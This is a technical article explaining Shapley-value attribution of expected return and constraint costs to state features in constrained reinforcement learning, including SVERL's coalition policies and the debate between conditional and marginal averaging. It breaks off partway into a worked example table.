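# Shapley-value attribution of reward and constraint costs to input features, and its axioms

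## Rewards, constraint costs and the division of credit

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a jointly produced result among the parties that produced it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 for games in which players form coalitions. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to the inputs of a model, giving each input a number, its attribution, for its share of the output. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The inputs are what the program observes, and the result to divide can be the reward it expects to collect. Many such programs must also keep some measure of harm under a limit, so an analyst has to decide whether to divide reward and harm separately or merge them first.

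### An agent with a budget

A reinforcement-learning program, or agent, acts in an environment. At each step it observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The state consists of state features, such as a self-driving car's speed, its distance to the car ahead and the colour of the next traffic light. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

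An action can bring rewards long after the agent takes it, so the usual measure of success is the return, the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Chance affects what happens next, so the agent tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average of G over everything that could follow. This standard model is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) sets out the model with states split into features from the start.

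A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of policy π, and J_c(π) for its constraint cost, the expected discounted sum of the cost signal. The agent's problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π with J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget, a number the designer picks. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, whose publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

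Constraint costs vary with the task. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, a simulated robot incurs a cost for hitting obstacles, breaking a speed limit, rising above a set height, touching the ground with a restricted limb or leaving its permitted region. The speed cost is either zero or a fixed amount at each step, while the height cost grows with the distance above the limit.

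The budget limits only the average cost across runs. A policy that has a cost of 0 in half its runs and 4 in the other half has a constraint cost of 2, so it satisfies a budget of 2. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) counts this expected-cost limit among the most popular formulations. It also lists stricter ones that require every run, or every step, to stay within the limit.

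A constraint can also force the best policy to randomise, which an unconstrained agent never needs to do. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. An agent on the left can stay, which earns 0 on both the main reward and a second signal, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on the second signal. An agent already on the right earns +1 on both. The second signal must average at least zero. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4 and moves right from there with probability q. Its main reward averages 0.25 + 0.75q and the second signal averages 0.25 − 0.75q, so q can be at most 1/3 and the average main reward at most 0.5. Always staying would meet the constraint but average only 0.25, and always moving would break the constraint.

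The budget is usually handled through the Lagrangian L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), whose nonnegative multiplier λ converts units of cost into units of reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The acceptable collision rate corresponds to the budget and the fine to λ, so training raises the fine if the car has too many collisions. In Kushwaha and colleagues' version of the rule, each update adds α(J_c(π) − d) to λ, where α is a small step size, so λ rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when it is under budget. If λ is held fixed and both signals are discounted at the same rate, the agent faces an unconstrained problem whose reward at each step is r − λc. Even the correct λ may not determine the policy. In the left-right example the correct λ is 1, but every value of q then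 gives the same total, 0.5, so λ alone does not identify q = 1/3 as the solution.

### How the Shapley value divides a result

A cooperative game consists of a set of n players and a function v that assigns a number to every coalition, or subset of players, including the empty set and the whole group. Game theorists call v the characteristic function, and often just "the game". Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, read v as the amount a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. Economists usually set the value of the empty coalition to zero. When the players are features, this value is the baseline result when no feature is known, and it can be any number.

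When player i joins a coalition C, the value changes by v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C), which is i's marginal contribution to C. But this contribution depends on which players are already in C. For example, a distance sensor may add a great deal to a car that has none, but nothing to a car that already has one.

Shapley's answer was to average. Let the players join one at a time in a random order, with all n! orders equally likely, and let P be the set of players who arrive before i. Player i's share is then

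φ_i(v) = the average of v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) over all n! orders.

Many orders put the same players ahead of i, so it is possible to group them and sum over coalitions instead:

φ_i(v) = Σ w(C) · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)], with w(C) = |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every coalition C that excludes i, and |C| is the number of players in C. The members of C can arrive in |C|! orders, and the n − |C| − 1 players who come after i can arrive in (n − |C| − 1)! orders. Multiplying these gives the number of orders in which exactly the members of C precede i, and dividing by n! gives the probability of this in a random order. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the pair. Every coalition size has the same total weight, so each coalition of a middle size has a smaller weight because there are more coalitions of that size.

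Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, work through a case with three players. Alone, the players are worth 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 18, players 1 and 3 are worth 21, players 2 and 3 are worth 23, and all three are worth 25. Player 1 adds 7 to the empty coalition, 7 to player 2, 7 to player 3, and only 2 to the other two together. The weighted sum is

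φ₁ = 7/3 + 7/6 + 7/6 + 2/3 = 32/6.

The same arithmetic gives 50/6 to player 2 and 68/6 to player 3, and the three shares add up to 25.

Shapley shares can differ greatly from the resources each player holds, as a voting example from Beechey and colleagues shows. In a parliament of 100 members, a motion needs a simple majority of 51 votes. Two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2, and members always vote with their party. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass a motion and 0 if it cannot. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can, since the large parties together have 98 votes and either of them with the small party has 51. Whatever the order of joining, the second party therefore turns a losing coalition into a winning one and gets all the credit. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a share of 2/6, or one third, and the party with 2 seats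 has as much voting power as either party with 49. The weighted sum gives the same share, because a large party contributes 1 when it joins the other large party and 1 when it joins the small one, each with weight 1/6, and nothing otherwise.

Marginal contributions can also be negative, and so can shares. Game theorists sometimes assume that merging two coalitions never lowers their combined payoff, but Beechey and colleagues drop that assumption because the formula does not need it. Negative shares are normal for constraint costs. For example, a sensor that helps a car avoid collisions has a negative share of the collision cost, which is desirable.

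Four requirements, the axioms, characterise this division.

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.
- Symmetry: two players have equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
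- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition has a share of zero.

Shapley proved in 1953 that his is the only rule that satisfies all four.

### From players to features

For almost half a century the Shapley value was mainly a tool for economists and political scientists. Shapley's examples from 1967 include a landlord and peasants who share a harvest, and traders who hold single gloves that are worth money only in pairs. By 2001 statisticians were using the value to divide a model's fit among its variables. Around 2010 Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied it to single predictions. In their game the players are the feature values of one input, such as a film's genre, length and cast, and the value of a coalition is the model's prediction given only the features in that coalition.

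A game with n features has 2ⁿ coalitions, more than a million for 20 features, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). According to Rozemberczki and colleagues, its main insight is that Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem, and that a sample of the coalitions is enough to approximate the solution.

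Researchers began using Shapley values to explain reinforcement learning agents in about 2019. Beechey and colleagues list eleven such works from 2019 to 2022 and object that many of them leave unclear what is being explained. An agent's behaviour is its choice of action. Its outcome is what it obtains by acting, such as its return, and a prediction is an estimate of that outcome. These are different quantities, so each needs its own game. According to Beechey and colleagues, none of the earlier approaches explained outcomes. They published a framework with a separate game for each of the three at a conference in 2023 and extended it in 2025.

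More recent work has focused on making the method practical. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to output attributions directly, then corrects them to satisfy the efficiency axiom. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the value estimate that an agent learns alongside its policy. *ReShap* (2026) attributes a policy's decisions to state features in settings with many features and actions.

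These works divide an action choice, a return or an estimate of a return, but Shapley's formula can divide other quantities too. Let R(C) be the expected return when the agent knows only the features in C, and let K(C) be its constraint cost in the same situation. R and K define two games with the features as players, and every feature has a share in each. Computing the shares requires specifying what the agent does when some features are hidden, and there is more than one reasonable way to specify this.

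### Why attribute reward and cost separately

Engineers who build constrained agents have a practical reason to keep reward and cost separate. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who folds safety into the reward has to choose a penalty before training, with no way to check beforehand which penalty will give the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Attributions of a merged signal also depend on the penalty. If λ is doubled and the policy stays the same, the car drives as before and collides just as often, but any feature with a share in the cost gets a different merged attribution.

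*SafeDojo* (2026), a training method for robots that follow instructions, estimates task reward and safety cost separately because a robot can make progress on its task while bumping into things, or avoid every collision and fail the task.

A single feature can also increase both reward and constraint costs. Suppose a distance sensor lets a car finish more trips by driving closer to traffic, and the car collides more often as a result. If the extra reward and the extra penalties roughly cancel, the sensor's merged attribution is close to zero, as it would be for a sensor the car ignores. An engineer would need to respond quite differently to those two sensors. Current tools can create this problem. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025), a software library for constrained agents, applies SHAP to a Q-value, the estimated return from taking a given action in a given state. If the rewards behind that estimate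 already include a safety penalty, the user sees only the net figure.

There is little evidence on whether people understand an agent better when they see reward and constraint costs separately. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) trains one estimator of future reward and another of future safety cost for the same fixed policy. It adds both estimates to a graph that summarises the agent's behaviour, and marks whether the task or safety drives each action. In the user study, participants did about as well with the older version of the graph, which lacks the two estimates. According to the paper, the new version's advantage is in debugging, where it helps developers find and patch the situations in which an agent breaks its constraints. The estimates describe states and actions, and the method does not divide them among features.

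An earlier experiment comes closer to feature attribution. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people without AI training watched an agent play a simple strategy game. The agent estimated its future score as a sum of six parts, such as points for destroying enemy forts and points lost for damaging friendly ones. Participants saw either a bar for each part, maps of which inputs each part was sensitive to, both, or neither. Those who saw both described the agent's method significantly better than those who saw neither (p = .005).

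The agent also wrongly expected heavy losses from hitting its own side even when it was attacking enemies, though it seemed to attack friendly units only when it had no other option. Only eight participants noticed, and all eight had seen the bars. A total score would have hidden the error, because the false losses made every total somewhat lower. But eight people is a small number, and the maps came from altering the inputs one at a time, not from Shapley values. All six parts also counted towards a single score, whereas a constraint cost has its own budget.

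## What happens when the agent cannot see some features

To compute R(C) or K(C), an analyst has to decide what the agent would do if it knew only the features in C. The trained policy needs a complete state to give action probabilities, so it is generally undefined for partial inputs, as *ReShap* points out. For example, a driving policy trained on speed, distance and the colour of a traffic light has no output for speed alone. Different reasonable assumptions about the hidden features can lead to quite different attributions for the same agent.

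*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduced the framework with the most developed set of assumptions, called Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL). Extending SVERL to constraint costs takes only one change.

### Two vehicles and a road sign

Beechey and colleagues illustrate their games with a vehicle that follows road signs to its destination. Each sign shows an arrow and a distance in miles, so the state has two features, direction and distance. The sign at the first junction reads (R, 10), and the vehicle turns right. The sign at the second reads (L, 2), and the vehicle turns left and arrives. Each turn gives a reward of −1, and arriving adds 10. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The vehicle could also reach the destination by turning left at the first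 junction, and that route is the same length. If it turns right at the second junction, it leaves the map and the trip ends with a return of −1.

Suppose that part of the sign at the second junction is hidden. Agent A follows the arrow if the arrow is visible and otherwise picks a turn at random. Agent B turns left if it sees either a left arrow or a distance of 2 miles, and picks at random only if it sees neither. When the whole sign is visible, the two agents drive identically.

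A guess at the second junction returns 9 half the time and −1 the other half, or 4 on average. Agent A's returns are therefore 9 with both features, 9 with direction only, 4 with distance only and 4 with neither. With two features, each coalition in the Shapley formula has weight 1/2, so the shares are

direction: ½(9 − 4) + ½(9 − 4) = 5

distance: ½(4 − 4) + ½(9 − 9) = 0.

Agent B's return is 9 unless both features are hidden. Each feature therefore adds 5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each has a share of 2.5. The two agents drive identically when the signs are in full view. Their attributions differ only because they act differently with partial information, and a real trained policy does not specify how to act in that case.

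### The coalition policy

SVERL fills this gap by averaging. Let s be the state to explain and s_C the values of the features in C. The agent knows s_C but not which of the matching states it is in. Its coalition policy averages the original policy over those states:

π_C(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) · π(a | s′).

The sum runs over all non-terminal states s′. The weights come from the steady-state distribution, which gives the share of time the agent spends in each state when it follows π. The probability p(s′ | s_C) is this distribution restricted to the states whose features in C match those of s, with their shares rescaled to add up to 1.

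The vehicle in the example makes half its decisions at each junction. If it sees a left arrow or a distance of 2 miles, only the second junction matches, so the coalition policy turns left. If it sees nothing, both junctions match, so the policy averages "always right" and "always left" and turns each way with probability one half. SVERL's coalition policy is therefore the same as Agent B's policy.

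Beechey and colleagues justify the average by proving that no other policy restricted to the features in C stays closer to π. Let g be any such policy, and measure its distance from π by the expected squared difference in the probability of action a. This splits into two parts:

E[(π(a | S) − g(a | S_C))²] = E[(π(a | S) − π_C(a | S))²] + E[(π_C(a | S) − g(a | S_C))²].

The first part does not involve g, and the second is zero when g equals π_C, so the coalition policy is the best imitation of the trained agent that the visible features allow. It may earn little reward, and it is not designed to drive more carefully when fewer features are visible. Any loss of return comes from failing to imitate π, which is what the attributions are meant to capture. The argument does not require π to be optimal, so the method also works for badly trained agents.

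The average can also assign probability to an action that is unavailable in s, such as marking an occupied square in a board game. Beechey and colleagues set that probability to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities.

### Games for behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The behaviour game for an action a is the coalition policy itself:

B_s(C) = π_C(a | s).

Its Shapley values divide among the features the difference between the probability of a when every feature is visible and the probability when none is. At the first junction, for example, an agent turns right with probability 1 if it sees the whole sign and 0.5 if it sees nothing. Direction gets all of the 0.5 difference for Agent A, and each feature gets 0.25 for Agent B. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the game uses the average action instead of a probability.

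The outcome game measures what the agent then obtains:

R_s(C) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π_C at every visit to s and π in every other state.

At the first junction, the arrow determines which way the vehicle turns, but either turn leads to a return of 8. Both features therefore have a share of zero in the outcome game.

The prediction game leaves the agent's behaviour alone. It takes some estimate V̂(s) of the expected return, from the agent itself or from an observer, and averages it over the matching states:

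P_s(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) · V̂(s′).

If the estimate is accurate, an observer who cannot see the sign predicts 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Either feature identifies the junction, so each has a share of −0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second. The distance gets credit even if the vehicle never uses it, because an observer can use it to tell how close the vehicle is to its destination.

None of these games directly compares two actions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, object that SVERL cannot explain why an agent prefers one action to another, or show by how much. They propose dividing among the features the difference between the best action's Q-value and an alternative's. The behaviour game partly addresses the objection, since it shows how much each feature raises the probability of either action, but it does not show how much better one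 action is. Because a Q-value estimates return, their proposal is closer to the prediction game than to the outcome game.

### Why the outcome game hides features in one state only

In the outcome game, the agent sees every feature again as soon as it leaves s, so any change in return comes from how it acts in s. If features stayed hidden, a drop in return could come from a mistake made several steps later, and the shares would no longer describe the features of s.

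The agent may visit s more than once, however, and the features are hidden on each visit. A small grid from the 2025 paper shows how much this can matter. Each move earns −1. In state 1 the right move is east, and north is blocked, so an agent that tries to go north loses a point and stays where it is. With both coordinates visible, the return from state 1 is 6. With neither, the coalition policy goes east with probability 1/7, because north is right nearly everywhere else. The agent then needs seven attempts on average to leave the state, and the return falls to 0. Knowing only y raises the probability of east to 1/3, for a return of 4, and knowing only x is enough for the full 6. The shares are

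x: ½(6 − 0) + ½(6 − 4) = 4

y: ½(4 − 0) + ½(6 − 6) = 2.

In the neighbouring state 2, where the right move is north, the y-coordinate's share is about −0.17. Seeing y without x raises the probability the agent assigns to being in state 1, so it goes east more often.

The first version of SVERL also had a global game, which hides the features in every state. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining agents' behaviour, describes the local game as changing the policy at one state, and the global game as changing it at every state and averaging the shares over the states the agent visits. In a grid like the one above, Beechey and colleagues found global shares of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. They suggest that a global analysis could show which parts of a self-driving car's observations matter most overall, so that planners know which parts of the road system to improve.

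The global game is the better model of a broken sensor, because the sensor stays broken from one junction to the next. But an agent that cannot see some features may reach states the original agent never visits. If no state in the original agent's experience matches the features still visible there, the coalition policy has nothing to average over, and the analyst has to add a rule for such cases.

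### The cost game

Beechey and colleagues study expected return and leave other outcomes to later work. Constraint cost is another outcome, and its game follows directly from the same construction. Keep the coalition policy and replace each reward with the cost signal:

K_s(C) is the expected discounted sum of costs starting from s under a policy that uses π_C whenever the agent is in s and π in every other state.

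This needs no new theory, because Shapley's result holds for any function that assigns a number to every coalition, and K_s does. The coalition policy can also stay the same, since it depends only on π and on how often the agent visits each state. It should stay the same, because if an analyst filled in hidden features differently for reward and cost, the two sets of shares would describe different hypothetical agents and could not sensibly be compared.

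Suppose the vehicle incurs a cost of 1 if it leaves the map. At the second junction, an agent that guesses leaves the map half the time, so its constraint cost is 0.5. The two games then give the following values.

| Agent and game at (L, 2) | Both features | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Share of direction | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, return | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
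| A, cost | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B, return | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B, cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The negative cost shares mean that the features help keep the vehicle on the map. Each reward share is exactly −10 times the matching cost share, because the only possible mistake here lowers the return by 10 and raises the cost by 1. In such a case, the engineer learns nothing from the cost shares beyond what the reward shares already show.

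When a harm leaves the reward unchanged, only the cost shares show that a feature helps the agent avoid it. Suppose instead that the left-hand route from the first junction is as long as the other but runs past a school and has a cost of 1. The return from the first junction is still 8 whatever the agent sees, so both reward shares are zero, which on their own would suggest that the first sign is useless. But an agent that sees nothing takes the school route half the time, so direction now has a cost share of −0.5 for Agent A, and each feature has −0.25 for Agent B.

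The cost game is also restricted to a single state. In the original example, no coalition at the first junction has any cost, because both routes are safe if the vehicle can read the signs that follow. A vehicle with a broken camera would turn right half the time, guess again at the second junction and sometimes leave the map. The local cost shares at the first junction omit this danger, which only a global cost game would include.

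If an agent has a built-in safety filter, the analyst must also decide whether to hide features from the filter, and either choice is legitimate. *SafeRL-Lite*, for instance, can block unsafe actions or replace them with safe ones. Hiding features only from the policy treats the filter as part of the environment. Because the filter still sees the full state, no coalition incurs the costs that it prevents, and every feature's share of those costs is zero. Hiding features from the filter as well treats it as part of the agent, and the shares may then be large.

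### Why a perfect safety record can empty the prediction game

Outcome and prediction attributions can differ completely. In Tic-Tac-Toe, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Beechey and colleagues examine a position in which the agent must mark the bottom-centre square to stop the opponent from completing a line. In the outcome game, the two squares the opponent has marked have the largest shares, because they show the agent where to block. In the prediction game, all nine squares have a share of zero. Every position the agent reaches ends in a draw, so the estimate is always 0 and no feature can change it.

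The two games can also give the same feature shares with opposite signs. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a small version of Mastermind, where the agent must guess a hidden code of two letters, each A or B. When the code is AB and the agent first guesses AA, it learns that one letter is in the right place. That clue has a large positive share in the outcome game because it narrows down the next guess. Its share in the prediction game is negative because it leaves two possible codes, while a clue of zero would have left only one.

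The Tic-Tac-Toe result has a counterpart for constraint costs. Suppose costs are never negative and a policy never incurs any in the states it visits. An accurate estimate of its future cost is then zero in all of those states. The prediction game averages these zeros for every coalition, so every marginal contribution and every attribution is zero. In the outcome game, K_s(C) is still positive whenever the coalition policy might take an action that leads to harm. For example, the road-sign vehicle never leaves the map, so an accurate estimate of the cost of leaving it is zero at both junctions, and so are the prediction game's attributions. The outcome game, however, correctly attributes a cost reduction of 0.5 to the sign at the second junction.

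An engineer could easily apply SHAP to a learned estimate of cost, as SafeRL-Lite does to Q-values. For a well-trained agent, the attributions may all be zero. This could mean that no feature matters for safety, or that the agent uses its features so well that no violations are left to predict, and the prediction game gives the same result in both cases.

The argument holds only if the cost is exactly zero, or at least the same in every state. An agent that is allowed a few collisions will usually be in more danger in some states than in others, so a good cost estimate will vary by state. Outcome attributions can also be zero. If the agent takes the same safe action in every state, hiding its features changes nothing, and the cost shares are rightly zero.

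Beechey and colleagues prove that, for every feature and every policy, prediction shares average to zero over all the states an agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The average therefore gives no information about which features matter. Each coalition's value is already an average of the estimate over matching states, so averaging these values over all visited states gives the overall mean, whichever features are in the coalition. Behaviour shares also average to zero. Outcome shares do not cancel in this way, so a summary of them over many states can still contain some information.

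### Retraining and placeholders

One alternative to averaging is to train a new agent for each subset of features, but the attributions then describe the new agents rather than the original one. Suppose engineers covered the sign at the second junction and retrained the vehicle for that junction alone. It would learn to turn left every time, for a return of 9 and a cost of 0, and both features would have shares of zero in both games. Those shares are correct for a vehicle built for that junction, which needs no sign, but they don't measure how much the existing vehicle relies on one. Beechey and colleagues add that training on partial information may not converge. And if the original agent was poor, a newly trained one may behave very differently.

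For ordinary prediction models, retraining and averaging can agree. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, used ten yes-or-no facts about people's drug use to predict whether they had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets and used its accuracy as that subset's coalition value. The resulting shares agreed with those from averaging a single model over matching people. This agreement is expected when a model gives the true probability for every complete input, because its average over matching inputs is then the true probability given the known features, which is what a retrained model would learn. Policies lack this property. If a policy turns left for half of the matching inputs and right for the other half, averaging it means choosing between them at random, and a retrained agent would often find something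 better.

An alternative that needs less computation is to replace a hidden feature with a fixed placeholder. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) lists zero, the mean and the median as common choices. These values can badly mislead an agent. To a driving policy, a distance of zero means that the car is touching an obstacle, not that the distance is unknown, and the policy will probably react accordingly. A special value that never occurs in real data does not help either, because an agent that never encountered it in training has not learned to treat it as missing information.

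Agents can learn to act without seeing some features if they are trained with hidden features from the start. In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) trained agents to play Connect Four while randomly hiding the colour of some pieces. Such an agent learns how to respond to partial information, so researchers don't have to define a response for it, and they can compare explanation methods by having them play against each other. However, Beechey and colleagues object that this method limits how many features are hidden at once to keep training stable, whereas the Shapley formula needs every coalition of visible features, including the smallest. The method also can't be applied to an agent that has already been trained in the usual way.

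Placeholders are still useful for calculating the coalition policy. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek leave the agent unchanged and train a second model to predict its action probabilities from states in which an impossible value replaces each hidden feature. Many different states look the same after this replacement, so the second model cannot predict the probabilities correctly for all of them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the agent's probabilities over those states, which is π_C.

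### Conditional and marginal averaging

SVERL uses conditional averaging, which draws the hidden features from states that match the visible ones. Marginal averaging keeps the visible features and takes the hidden ones from any state the agent visits, whether it matches or not:

π_C(a | s) = Σ p(s′) · π(a | the features in C from s, the rest from s′).

The two rules give the same result if the features are independent. In the road-sign example the features are dependent, so the rules produce different agents. Suppose the vehicle's program reads only the arrow. When only the distance is visible, marginal averaging gives the program an arrow from a random junction, so it turns at random, as Agent A does. Conditional averaging, as shown above, gives Agent B. The two agents can therefore be the same vehicle under different averaging rules. At the second junction, marginal averaging gives direction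 the whole reward share of 5 and the whole cost share of −0.5, while conditional averaging splits both evenly between direction and distance. If the program read only the distance, the marginal shares would go entirely to distance, and the conditional shares would not change.

Marginal averaging also creates states that cannot occur. It can show the vehicle a sign that reads (R, 2), though no such sign exists on its route. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, in which averaging can produce someone who has never married and is a husband. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional averaging because nobody can interpret what a policy does in a meaningless state. In an outcome game, the averaging changes only the policy's input, and the environment still starts from the real state. But a neural network's response to an impossible input may be more or less arbitrary,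 and an arbitrary action can cause a collision in the simulation. The features would then receive shares of a cost that the averaging created.

#### The case for marginal averaging

The main argument on the other side comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). Its example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so there is ½ to divide between the inputs. Under conditional averaging, knowing that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output to 1, because x₁ must also be 1. The second input therefore gets ¼, half of the total, though the function never uses it. Under marginal averaging, the second input gets 0 and the first gets ½.

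Janzing and colleagues distinguish between observing an input's value and setting it. Observing one input's value changes the likely values of related inputs, while setting it by hand leaves the others as they were. They argue that explaining an algorithm means asking what its inputs cause it to do, so an analyst should set inputs. Marginal averaging does this by setting some inputs and leaving the rest alone. To make this argument, they separate the real features of an object from the numbers that enter the program. How the real features influence each other does not matter here, because the program's output depends only on the numbers it receives.

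They also ran experiments on linear models, where they took the true contribution of an input to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. In 1,000 runs with simulated data and another 1,000 with smartphone motion data, marginal averaging came closer to this standard than conditional averaging did. This result was bound to happen, because for a linear model the marginal Shapley value equals that quantity, apart from sampling error. The experiments show how far conditional values can differ from the standard, but they give readers who do not accept the standard no reason to prefer marginal averaging.

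*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) calls conditional averaging fundamentally flawed. For two features, Rozenfeld shows that the conditional values are the average of two causal analyses, one assuming that the first feature influences the second and the other assuming the reverse. Conditional averaging therefore treats a correlation as if it were causation in both directions. Rozenfeld admits that marginal averaging can produce impossible inputs, such as a driver's licence holder under 16, but regards this as a practical problem that better data or models can reduce.

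#### The reply

Frye and colleagues argue that the problem is more than practical, because a model's behavior on impossible inputs can determine the explanation. They trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its direct use of sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Marginal averaging gave sex a share of zero in the adjusted network, while conditional averaging explained both networks similarly. If the adjusted network can infer a person's sex from other features, it can be as biased as before, and the marginal explanation will not show it.

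In a second test with a known right answer, they generated data with 20 related features and made 1% of the cases outliers by giving the first five features values that clashed with the rest. A detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give the five largest shares to those five features. Marginal averaging failed to do so in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two-thirds when the data had the most. Conditional averaging made far fewer errors. Marginal averaging had created new outliers by combining features from different cases.

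Both sides are right about their own examples, because Janzing and colleagues want to know which inputs a program uses, while Frye and colleagues want to know what information its output depends on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends marginal averaging for debugging and conditional averaging for measuring how informative a feature is, and recommends that authors always name the one they use. An engineer looking for a fault in a constrained agent's policy network has good reason to use marginal averaging. Conditional averaging is better for finding out what information keeps the agent within its constraints, though the engineer can expect related features to share the credit.

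Marginal averaging gives unused inputs a share of exactly zero. Beechey and colleagues point out that this property, its main attraction, matters less for neural networks, which tend to use every input at least slightly. Their point about exact zeros is fair, but conditional averaging can still give a large share to a feature the network barely uses, so the objection from Janzing and colleagues applies in a weaker form.

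As a compromise, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, set the visible inputs by hand, as in marginal averaging, but discard any combination outside a region of realistic inputs. This protects the explanation from arbitrary behaviour on impossible inputs, but someone has to define what counts as realistic or train a classifier to identify it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another compromise, using knowledge of how the features influence one another to separate a feature's direct effect on the output from its effect through other features. This requires a causal model, which engineers may have for a simulator they built but often lack for the real world.

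In practice, the choice often depends on the software used. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of TreeSHAP, a popular tool for decision-tree models, use marginal averaging by default. The software package *shapr* (2025) specialises in conditional averaging, on the grounds that marginal values are misleading when features depend strongly on each other. People may also prefer the less realistic method. In a study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws every hidden feature independently, which creates even more impossible inputs than ordinary marginal averaging.

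### Whether the attributions are causal

An outcome attribution has two steps. The first derives a coalition policy from the visible features. With marginal averaging, this step is causal because it intervenes on the numbers that enter the program. With conditional averaging, it relies on which features and actions occurred together in the agent's experience, so the distance sign gets credit even if the program ignores it. The second step is always causal. The analyst runs the fixed coalition policy from the real state and records the return or the cost, so any difference between two coalitions is an effect of acting differently.

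Neither method predicts what would happen if the world changed. If the distance to an obstacle has a cost share of −0.3, moving the obstacle would not necessarily change the cost by 0.3. The cost game leaves the obstacle in place and varies only the agent's knowledge of it, whereas moving the obstacle would change both the danger and what the agent observes.

Beechey and colleagues warn that their attributions do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning, and that any explanation based on them needs a separate test. In their Minesweeper example, some unopened squares with mines under them had negative outcome shares. A natural explanation is that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. To check, they calculated how much each square contributed to the probability that the agent would open that same square. The unopened squares' contributions were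 positive, which supports the explanation, though the outcome shares alone did not guarantee it.

Beechey and colleagues' own earlier work shows how easily an explanation of feature contributions can go wrong. Their 2023 paper analysed a simulated taxi going to collect a passenger, and reported that its y-coordinate contributed more to performance than its x-coordinate. They reasoned that a taxi that knows x but not y is more likely to attempt a pick-up in the wrong place, which carries a heavy penalty. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. They still considered the explanation partly right, but it had covered only some of the coalitions.

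## One value function for expected reward and constraint penalties

The reward game R and the cost game K give every feature two shares. An engineer may want a single number, for instance to rank a robot's sensors by overall worth. This requires a combined game v that assigns each coalition one value based on its expected return and its constraint cost. Safe reinforcement learning offers many ways to penalize constraint cost, but researchers designed them to train agents rather than explain them, and two penalties that produce the same trained policy can rank its features in opposite orders.

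### Two sensors and five games

In this example, a robot has two features, the distance to the nearest obstacle (feature 1) and the direction of its goal (feature 2). The invented numbers below are its expected return and constraint cost, measured from the start of a run, under the coalition policies of the previous section.

| | Neither | Distance only | Direction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
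| Expected return R | 10 | 8 | 18 | 16 |
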